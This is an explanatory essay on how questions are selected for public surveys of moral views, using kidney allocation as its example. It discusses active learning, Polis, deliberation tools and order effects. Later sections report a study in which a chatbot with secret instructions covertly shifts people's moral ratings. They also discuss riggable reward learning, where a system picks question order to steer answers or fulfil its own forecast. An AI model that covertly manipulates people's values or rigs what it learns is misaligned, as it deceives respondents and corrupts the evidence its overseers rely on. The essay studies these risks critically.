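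| Answers to the 50/50 and 95/5 questions | Margin of error, 50/50 question | Margin of error, 95/5 question | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 4.4 points | 1.9 points | 15% above the minimum |
| 696 and 304 | 3.7 points | 2.5 points | Minimum |
| 840 and 160 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points | 15% above the minimum |
| 1,000 and 0 | 3.1 points | No estimate | – |

The agreed question should therefore still get almost a third of the answers. The third row divides answers in proportion to each question's variance instead of its standard deviation, which does no better overall than dividing them equally. Collecting answers to the agreed question also guards against a bad forecast. A ranking based on GPT-5's predictions would miss over half of the most divisive scenarios, so people will disagree on some questions that look settled.

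A different aim would change the allocation. If the authority only wants to know which answer has a majority, a few dozen answers are enough for the 95/5 question, and no sample can settle an exact 50/50 split. The extra answers would be most useful on a question that divides people 55 to 45, where it takes about 380 to show that the larger side is larger. If the authority wants to know why people dissent, 304 answers to the 95/5 question are too few, because only about 15 will come from dissenters.

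### Choosing who answers

People who resemble each other tend to give similar answers, so a program can also save effort by asking only some of them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, built a system that chooses the question and the respondents together. In each round it takes four steps:

1. A language model trained on earlier survey answers estimates how much each candidate question would reduce the uncertainty about every person's other answers. The system adds up these gains and picks the question with the largest total.
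2. A second model, a neural network that links people to their demographic traits and past answers, sorts them into clusters. The system asks the person nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. The second model uses the new answers to fill in what everyone else would probably have said.
4. The system adds both the real and the filled-in answers to its records and starts again.

The system favors questions whose answers help predict many other answers, and these aren't necessarily the questions that divide people most. If everyone disagreed on a question for unrelated reasons, their answers would predict few others, so the question's total gain would be low. Ding and colleagues tested the system on three existing opinion datasets, where they could check its predictions against real answers. On CES, a large US election survey, it improved predictions by more than 12% in relative terms when it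 could ask only a tenth of the people in each round.

The system is most likely to misrepresent people who differ from others in their cluster, since it may never ask them and will fill in their neighbours' views instead. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) found that a related shortcut, surveying AI-simulated people, estimated public opinion poorly and was especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Ding and colleagues' method has an advantage because it collects new answers from real people in every round. But a method can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a minority, so a moral survey should check some of the system's predictions by asking randomly chosen people directly.

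### First reactions and considered answers

Most surveys record first reactions, which show what people think with the information they already have. This is useful to a hospital that wants to know how the public will respond to a new policy next week. Considered answers, given after people have learned more and heard objections, are better evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. But they no longer describe the views of the wider public, because most people have not learned the same information or heard the same objections.

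The American system for allocating kidneys went through a process of this kind. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that critics in the early 2000s thought the system treated some patients unfairly. Officials held public consultations and, after many rounds of comments, adopted a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups welcomed the formula, but the process took 20 years.

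A deliberative poll tries to produce considered answers within a few days. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988, and it usually works like this:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and ask everyone in it to fill in a questionnaire.
2. Those who agree to take part receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, each with a moderator, and write questions for experts.
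4. Experts with opposing views answer the questions in front of all the groups.
5. The participants fill in the questionnaire again. A control group that did not take part shows how much opinion would have moved anyway.

In the 2019 poll *America in One Room*, about 500 registered US voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy. One proposal would have required undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally. Support among Republican participants fell from 79% to 40%. A program that relied on the first questionnaire would have listed this as a question on which Republicans mostly agreed, but they were much more evenly divided after the discussions. Because deliberation can reveal a division as well as resolve one, people designing a survey to guide policy should choose some questions by how much answers change after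 discussion, not only by how far apart they are at the start.

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the topic and the proposals. They usually ask an advisory committee with members from several sides to check that the briefing is balanced. Participants control little of the agenda beyond their questions to the experts. An algorithm could help by picking proposals that divided respondents in the first questionnaire, but somebody would still have to write the proposals, and whoever controls the agenda has influence.

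Deliberative polls are also hard to enlarge. Fishkin describes a trilemma among including many people, giving them an equal voice and having them think carefully. A referendum achieves the first two, and a deliberative poll achieves the last two. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, examines whether automated moderation could bring deliberation to many more people, and whether those people would then vote differently.

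### Surveys that participants help to write

In a wiki survey, participants write many of the questions themselves. Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy set out three criteria in 2015: people can answer as many items as they like, they can add items of their own, and earlier answers influence which items appear next. One such survey, *All Our Ideas*, has participants choose the better of two proposals at a time, so it is suitable for ranking options. Another, *Polis*, shows one statement at a time and lets participants agree, disagree or pass.

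Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns these votes into a map of opinion. It records each agreement as 1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0. It then places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into two to five opinion groups. To decide which statement to show next, it calculates a priority for each statement c:

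Priority(c) = [P_agree(c) × (1 − P_pass(c)) × (1 + E(c)) × (1 + 2^(3 − N(c)/5))]²

P_agree and P_pass are the estimated shares of people who agree and who pass, and N is the number of votes so far. E, the statement's extremity, is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if their only vote were to agree with it. The last factor is 9 for a new statement, 2 after 15 votes and very close to 1 after 40. The chance that a person sees a statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements they have not yet voted on.

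The table applies the formula to four invented statements about kidneys. Three of them have 200 votes each and no passes. The extremity figures are assumptions.

| Statement | Agree | Extremity | Priority | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals should publish how they rank patients | 93% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 13% |
| Parents should come before people without children | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19% |
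| Hospitals should draw lots between similar patients | 50% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Former donors should come first (new, no votes) | – | 0 | 5.1 | 64% |

Polis gives new statements priority, so a view that nobody anticipated can reach other participants quickly. The second and third statements divide people equally, but the one about parents is five times as likely to appear because it separates one opinion group from another. People within each group disagree about drawing lots, so a person's view on it is little help in placing them on the map. Polis therefore favours statements that distinguish groups, along with popular ones, and can neglect a moral question that divides people within every group.

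The wording also matters, because the first factor is larger when more people agree with a statement. A statement that 70% agree with gets (0.7 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 5.4 times as much weight from that factor as one that 30% agree with, although both divide people equally. A higher extremity can make up some of the difference for a statement that few people accept.

Polis selects statements unevenly, but any approved statement may appear to any participant at any time, according to *Semi Randomly*, a guide from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis. This keeps every statement in the sample and makes it possible to correct for the uneven selection later.

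Polis's best-known success came before the software had its routing formula, so it does not test the formula. In 2015, Taiwan's government was considering how to regulate Uber, and nearly 2,000 people joined a Polis discussion. About 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements, and 98 remained after moderation. Participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance. The case shows the benefit of letting people write statements and of grouping their votes. Small and colleagues acknowledge that routing has since introduced a problem, because their method for placing people who have cast few votes on the map makes assumptions that no longer hold when the software shows the most revealing statements first.

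### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have used such methods to ask the public how their models should behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) worked with Anthropic to ask 1,002 US adults to vote on rules for a chatbot through Polis. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained, so the average person voted on about a seventh of the final list.

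Huang and colleagues chose which statements became rules by agreement rather than uncertainty. They used Polis's measure of group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of agreement in each opinion group. If 95% of one group and 91% of the other want hospitals to publish their rankings, the score is 0.95 × 0.91 = 0.86. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other want parents to come first, it is 0.09. A statement with majority support can also fall well below the cut-off, since agreement from everyone in one group and 45% of the other gives only 0.45. Huang and colleagues saw no natural threshold, so they set the cut-off at about 0.72 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own rules.

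A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics. But the method left out the statements that most divided the two groups, so the model had the least guidance on the questions where the public disagreed most. Anthropic has not since put its rules to a public vote, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the current rules as the company's own vision of how its model should behave.

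For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's staff chose chatbot requests with disagreement in mind, selecting those for which the best reply "may be subjective", but they did not calculate disagreement. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's published specification, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

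*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff picked twelve principles from the specification that people could reasonably interpret differently depending on their values, such as fairness and empathy, and wrote realistic requests around them. This should find more contested cases than a random sample would, but it relies on staff to recognise where the public disagrees. They would leave out a conflict if the answer seemed obvious to everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI notes that its choice of requests shaped the feedback.

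Participants could also write their own criteria for a good reply, but only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so new ideas could not spread as they do in Polis. Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria, including conflicting ones, and a short version with up to four compatible criteria per request. The two versions predicted the crowd's combined ranking of replies almost equally well, matching it on 75% and 76% of comparisons. Removing the conflicting criteria hardly affected the score, so an average ranking is a poor test of whether a summary has preserved disagreement.

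OpenAI did use disagreement after collecting the answers. It used a reasoning model to look for patterns in how people's answers differed from the specification, and to propose changes to the specification that would resolve those differences. OpenAI did not ask the participants about the final proposals. Doing so would be a natural use of active learning, because each proposal is a specific question raised by earlier answers. Questions could also come from the thousands of requests on which different models' responses conflict.

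### Consultations and assemblies in 2026

California ran one of the largest recent public consultations on AI, opening its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. Participants chose to join, so their views may not represent those of all Californians. The themes are also broad. Asking who should pay when a hospital's software harms a patient would reveal more disagreement than asking whether companies should be accountable.

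Anthropic's consultation was more open-ended. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, an AI interviewer talked with Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. The same person often expressed both hope and alarm, which suggests that many people are torn. A poll that made everyone choose between "hopeful" and "worried" could have made them look like two opposed camps. The interviews covered only Claude users, so they cannot show how the wider public feels.

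Poll questions about a single issue can also make it seem to matter more to people than it does. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered US voters, commissioned for a new organisation started by Alex Bores, a politician who had been a target of the AI industry. Half thought AI was moving too fast, and voters from both parties wanted the public to decide its future. Yet AI came last in a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about.

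A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen at random, who hear evidence over several meetings and then write recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global assembly independent of governments and AI companies. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants local assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. Assembly members have more freedom than participants in a deliberative poll, which only measures opinion on proposals that others have written, but the organisers still decide the opening question. Asking how fast AI should advance will produce a different discussion from asking who should control it.

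### What AI has added to deliberation

So far, AI systems have been used more to help people discuss questions than to choose them. The standard point of comparison is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a divided group can support. Participants first write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. Participants criticise it, and the system then drafts revised statements and selects one in the same way.

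The original experiments, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, a modest advantage. It also reports that discussion through the system reduced disagreement within groups, while discussion without a mediator did not.

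People can disagree less without having reached a better view, and a system built to please the group might play down a minority's objection. The evidence on minority views is fairly reassuring, since Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minorities more than their proportional weight. The system does not choose the question, but its predicted rankings could also help with that choice. The draft statement on which those rankings differ most would show the group what it still has to discuss.

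*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 1,173 Americans in groups of three discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar written questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

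A language model scored the group discussions for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which means a randomly chosen chatbot group would have about a 59% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected alone. The benefit came from groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy. The same type of model served as both chatbot and judge, so participants may have picked up habits from the chatbot that this model scores highly. Checks against a different model and against human ratings of 108 messages make this less worrying.

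The chatbot also changed when people revised their opinions. Its users did so after the private conversation, while other participants did so after the group discussion. Li and colleagues cite similar evidence from citizens' juries, where opinions moved more while people were gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion. If this pattern holds, whoever writes the briefing or the chatbot's instructions may have more influence than the moderator. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes checking such influence by comparing how people's views change after talking with a language model to how views on the same proposals changed in past deliberative polls. The reliability of this check depends on the quality of the polls' own briefings.

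*Habermolt* (2026) points out that mediators such as the Habermas Machine still need people to read, write and come back, so human attention limits how large the deliberations can be. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save the most effort, but Smith's findings on simulated respondents suggest that the representatives could misstate some groups' views. People would at least need to answer the questions their representatives were least sure about.

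### Do divisive questions exaggerate conflict?

Critics of choosing the most divisive questions can point out that a survey influences how people see their own society. Suppose a health authority has 100 possible questions about kidneys, and the public largely agrees on 80 of them. If a program puts the ten most divisive to the public and the authority publishes the results, readers will see only disagreement. Small and colleagues warn that measuring one aspect of social life can make people overrate its importance.

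Wording can add to the problem. In the Taiwanese discussion, people who opposed Uber tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Choosing the most divisive statements would favour the one about manners, although the one about improving services is more useful to a government writing a regulation.

One response is to use methods that search for agreement across groups. Group-aware consensus would favour the sentence about improving taxi services, and the Habermas Machine is designed to write such sentences. These methods also avoid a weakness of majority voting, which lets a large group adopt a statement that a smaller one strongly rejects.

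Searching for division can exaggerate conflict, but searching for agreement can hide it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. On Volpe's reading, Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not want deliberation to be organised around consensus. A hospital that publishes only the principles everyone accepts still has to face the question of dependents, because its software has to pick patient A or patient B.

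Divisive questions show a group what it needs to discuss, and statements with broad support later show which rules it could adopt without overruling anyone. A public report on the results should include both, along with the share of all candidate questions on which people agreed, estimated by asking a random sample of those questions. If a division remains after discussion, the authority can publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* describes methods, developed by Fish and colleagues, for choosing a set of statements that represents views in proportion to how many people hold them. Supporters and opponents of counting dependents would then each find their position in the report, although the hospital would still have to decide between them.

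## How the choice of questions can change people's values

A survey made up only of divisive questions can mislead the people who read its results and change the views of the people who answer it. Someone unsure which of two patients should get a kidney may settle on one because of what the program asked a minute earlier. Ordinary instability makes answers vary in no particular direction, but the choice and order of questions can push many people the same way. This is steering if they would not endorse the reason for the change.

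### Five routes

Suppose a program asks people who should receive a kidney. Its questions could change their views in five ways.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Order | A participant favours a father of three over an otherwise identical patient, then favours dependents again in a much closer case. If the closer case had come first, they would have chosen the other patient. |
| Commitment to earlier answers | A participant puts a former heavy drinker lower on the list. When the program then asks about a general rule, they agree that people who damaged their own health should wait longer, because rejecting the rule would seem inconsistent. |
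| Attention | Twenty questions in a row mention work hours and none mentions pain. The participant starts to see a transplant mainly as a way of getting people back to work. |
| Options | The program offers only patient A and patient B. A participant who would have preferred to draw lots comes to think that one of them must deserve the kidney more. |
| Feedback loop | Early answers suggest that people care about dependents, so the program asks about dependents more often. This makes dependents seem more important, and the new answers confirm what the program had learned. |

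An early question may affect later answers because people want to be consistent or because it draws their attention to something they would have overlooked, and both can happen at once.

### The trolley problem in two orders

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested how the order of moral scenarios affected the judgments of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order. One was always Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path to stop it, or Drop, in which a lever drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely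 morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, people rated flipping the switch as slightly good if they judged it first, and slightly bad if they had just judged Push or Drop. Ratings of Push hardly changed, so an early question had the most influence on the case where people's views were least firm. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave it the same rating as Push, compared with 45% when Push came first. Both groups had read the same two cases by the end, so a difference in information cannot explain this.

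The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, called themselves experts on it or said they already had a stable opinion. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. That gap was larger than for other philosophers, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

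Changing the wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky response when the question described how many people would die, but only 32% did when it described how many would be saved. When they then answered a similar question with the opposite wording, their answers were closer to those people gave under the first wording. A program that describes one kidney policy by the lives it saves and another by the deaths it allows could therefore change people's answers, even if it picked the policies fairly.

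Some order effects might have a reasonable explanation. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's blog, Sam Rickless suggested that judging Push first makes people notice that flipping a switch is also an action, while judging Switch first makes them notice that flipping the switch only diverts an existing threat. Both facts are relevant, so on this account the order changes people's judgments by directing their attention. But people who have noticed both facts should reach the same view in either order, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants reached different views depending on the order.

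The order of questions creates a particular problem for active learning, because the program gives different people different questions. Suppose two people have the same views but happen to answer the first question differently because both find it a close choice. The program then asks them different questions, and the order of those questions may push their views apart, in which case the data would show a disagreement that the program helped to create.

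### From cases to general rules

A general rule can affect policy more than a judgment about one case, so it matters whether earlier cases influence which rules people accept. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the cases philosophers had considered influenced whether they then accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect. This doctrine could justify flipping the switch but not pushing the man.

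In Schwitzgebel (2012), *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The experiment also included pairs of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who does or doesn't hit someone. When the order of both pairs encouraged philosophers to judge the two cases in each pair differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with only 28% when both orders encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Among people with doctorates who specialised or had competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

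Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases influenced some philosophers' judgments, and that they then chose a principle that fitted those judgments. This is the commitment route. Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine did not depend on the order, perhaps because many did not see how the doctrine was connected to the cases.

The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this result. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 51% and 58%, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had predicted. The new questionnaire put the questions about disasters between the trolley cases and the doctrine and left out the cases about moral luck, which may have weakened any effect. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original and did not know about the earlier research,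 too few to show whether the first result would hold up. Order clearly affects judgments about trolley cases, but the evidence that it also affects people's principles is mixed.

The 2015 experiment did find that the choice of case mattered. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had judged Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who had judged Drop. In both cases the person's death is a means of saving the others, and the main difference is whether the killer touches the victim, which is irrelevant to the doctrine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that people who had reacted strongly to the pushing then used the doctrine to explain their reaction. Among philosophers, the difference was smaller (63% and 57%) and could be due to chance. The experiment resembles what a question-selecting program does, since the program also has to pick one of several similar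 cases.

All these experiments measured answers within a single questionnaire, so they do not show whether anyone still held the changed view a week later.

### When questions leave judgments unchanged

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested whether drawing attention to particular considerations changes people's judgments. They asked 301 people about 25 reasons for jumping a queue, such as needing a clean spoon at a deli or having a flight that leaves in 20 minutes. Before judging whether the act was acceptable, half the participants answered questions about how it would affect everyone in the queue and what would happen if everybody in that situation did the same. The other half made the judgment first.

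The order made no significant difference to the judgments in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suggest that people already weigh these considerations when they judge a case, so asking about them adds nothing. The study could have missed moderate effects, because each participant saw only one of three settings. That left roughly 50 people per order for each scenario, and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the difference between orders. But an effect in the same direction across all the scenarios would probably have shown up in some of them.

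This result suggests that the attention route has less effect when people are already familiar with what a question asks about. Most people have stood in queues and know what happens if someone pushes in, but few have thought about what makes one kidney patient more deserving than another. A question about a patient's dependents is more likely to change someone's view if they had never considered dependents.

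### What a middle option changes

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (November 2026), Roser compared five US surveys about AI that used random samples. Two of them illustrate how much the answer options may matter.

| | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned or more excited? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm or more good? | 55% | – | 34% |

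The positive share was almost four times as large in the Quinnipiac poll, where at most 11% of people gave an answer other than "more harm" or "more good". Pew's middle option may have attracted people with mildly positive views, but it cannot be the only cause of the difference. About two-thirds of the people who chose it would have to lean positive to explain the whole difference, and adding the remaining third to Pew's negative share would bring it to about 64%, well above Quinnipiac's 55%. The questions also differ in substance, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited. In addition, Pew and Quinnipiac ran their surveys at different times and in different ways.

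In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive, so the options and wording affected how large each side looked but not which side was larger. On a moral question that divides people more evenly, they could also change which side is larger. For example, if 45% would choose patient A, 40% would choose patient B and 15% would draw lots, removing the lottery could make B the most common choice.

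Roser's comparison shows differences in what people report but can't show whether the options changed anyone's mind. Extra options can also influence a choice even when nobody would pick them. For example, adding a third patient who is slightly worse than A in every respect may make A look better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a post on a news site for philosophers, reports that later research confirmed the earlier findings about philosophers' judgments and found that irrelevant options also influence those judgments. It adds that researchers had tested only a handful of such effects on moral philosophers.

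### Five minutes with a chatbot that had a goal

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, published in April 2026, studied a chatbot that deliberately used questions to change people's moral views. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

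The chatbot had secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. If a rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. To make people stricter, it brought up points such as irreversible harm and neglected alternatives. To make them more lenient, it mentioned the person's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the damage could be repaired. It was told to present these points "through questions and comparisons" and never to state which way it was pushing.

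| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot encouraged a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Conversation about a harmless topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation and came back two weeks later. Among all 47 who came back, ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The further changes over the two weeks were too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the act.

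Participants rated the two kinds of chatbot as about equally convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because one kind of chatbot only chatted about topics like pets and wasn't arguing for anything. Asking participants whether they had felt pushed would have been a better test.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but extreme ratings also tend to drift that way when people answer again. To check for this drift, the researchers looked separately at high and low ratings in the control conversations. Neither group changed right after the conversation, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But high control ratings fell over the next two weeks, so it is less clear how much of the later difference was due to the chatbot.

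Five minutes of even-handed discussion might also have made people more moderate. The control conversations can't rule this out because they were not about the acts. A better experiment would include a neutral chatbot that discusses the same act. The experiment would also push some people away from the middle of the scale.

The study tested deliberate persuasion in a small sample, and it shows that a chatbot can change people's moral ratings by raising considerations selectively in conversation. A program that chooses questions only to learn about people has no target rating, and the study does not estimate how much such a program would change their views.

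### Agreeing with an AI

A questioner can influence people more directly by revealing its own answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people went along with a group's wrong answers. They asked 165 people in Russia about 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. Others heard answers from what they believed was an AI, with or without a short justification. The "AI" was a human assistant playing recordings of a robotic voice. A control group answered without any influence.

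The scripted answers went against common moral views on 12 of the 18 dilemmas. On the study's index, where a lower number means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the first two was too small to distinguish from chance, so an AI that gave a sentence or two of justification influenced people about as much as six other people did.

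The kind of influence seems to have differed between the human group and the AI that gave reasons. Participants answered both aloud and on a private form. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, which suggests that people often gave in publicly without changing their minds. With the AI, 2.6% differed, and Venerina and colleagues conclude that it had genuinely changed participants' moral judgments.

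That conclusion goes further than the data support. The main analysis compared the three influenced groups with one another, so it shows which influences were stronger but not how far each moved people from the view they would have held alone. The index is also hard to interpret, because the researchers describe it as the distance from answers based on the control group but count a small distance as conformity. Still, the result is a good reason for interview designers to keep the model's own verdict out of its questions. For example, "Since harming one person would save five, would you act?" includes an argument for acting.

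### Close calls are easier to influence

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, studied which people change their minds. They asked 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person in the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Each participant then read an argument from ChatGPT against their own answer and judged the case again. 32% reversed their answer on the switch case and 37% on the footbridge case.

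In both cases, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to change sides. In the switch case, people with less confidence in their first answer were also more likely to change sides. General trust in AI made no significant difference. The order of the two cases also had no significant effect on how often people changed sides or how far their ratings moved. This does not contradict Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that order affects first judgments, because it concerns how people responded to the counterarguments.

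The study had no group that answered twice without reading any arguments, and none that read the same arguments from a person, so some participants might have changed sides anyway. If people go against their usual answer 13% of the time, as they did on the contested kidney pairs, and each answer is independent, about 23% will give different answers on two occasions (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). The figure was probably lower in this study, because the experimenter reminded participants of their first answer before they gave the second.

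Active learning tends to select close calls, the cases where a leading phrase or a badly placed earlier question is most likely to change the answer. A program that asks only about close calls therefore needs more careful wording than a survey of random cases.

### When a system gains from changing the answer

Questions can steer people by accident, but a system may also earn rewards for steering them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn which goal to pursue while already earning rewards for pursuing it. Such a system can sometimes earn more reward by changing what it learns than by learning accurately.

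Armstrong and colleagues distinguish two properties of a learning process. It is influenceable if the learner's actions affect its conclusions in any way other than by revealing facts that were already settled. It is riggable if the learner's choice of actions can change what it concludes on average.

In the main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor. The child chooses one parent to ask for advice and always accepts the answer. Being a banker earns a reward of 10, and being a doctor earns 1.

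| What the parents would answer | Type of learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child does not know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same settled fact |
| Each is equally likely to choose either career, independently of the other | Influenceable but not riggable | The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
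| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it | Riggable | The child can choose the career by choosing the parent |

Armstrong and colleagues built a small simulated world in which a learner walks to a parent, then to a pile of money or a stethoscope. In the riggable case, the learner made a detour to ask the mother. It could already predict that she would say "banker", so asking gave it no information, but the money would count in full only once her answer was on record. With the detour, its reward was 9.5, instead of the 9.9 it could have had by going straight to the money.

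In another version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the learner again had this information. It avoided asking, so its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, and it took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own mixed goal, but −0.1 by the goal either parent would have given it. In a survey, the same incentives could lead a system to ask questions only because of the answers it expects, or to leave out any question whose answer would lower its score.

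### One rule, two orders: 70% or 40%

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether people endorse the rule that patients with dependents should get priority. Before asking about the rule, a system asks people to compare two pairs of patients. One pair is a father of three and an otherwise identical patient who has no children. The other is a patient with one dependent and someone who has waited six years longer. Suppose 70% of people endorse the rule when the question about the father is asked first, but only 40% do when the question about the longer wait is asked first. These numbers are invented, but the gap is smaller than the one between 70% and 28% in the 2012 study of philosophers.

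The average conclusion people reach depends on the order of the questions, so the process is riggable, meaning that the system can shift the average by choosing the order. At least 30% of people would have given a different answer if the system had used the other order. The system's choice of order depends on what it is rewarded for.

| The system earns a reward for | Father first (70%) | Long wait first (40%) | Order it chooses |
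|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the next person's answer | 0.88 bits of uncertainty | 0.97 bits of uncertainty | Father first |
| Matching its own forecast of 65% | Off by 5 points | Off by 25 points | Father first |
| Matching its own forecast of 45% | Off by 25 points | Off by 5 points | Long wait first |

The uncertainty is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. A system rewarded for certainty will therefore start with the father, because that order makes people's answers more predictable, and report that most people endorse the rule. If it is instead rewarded for accurate forecasts, it will choose whichever order makes its forecast come true.

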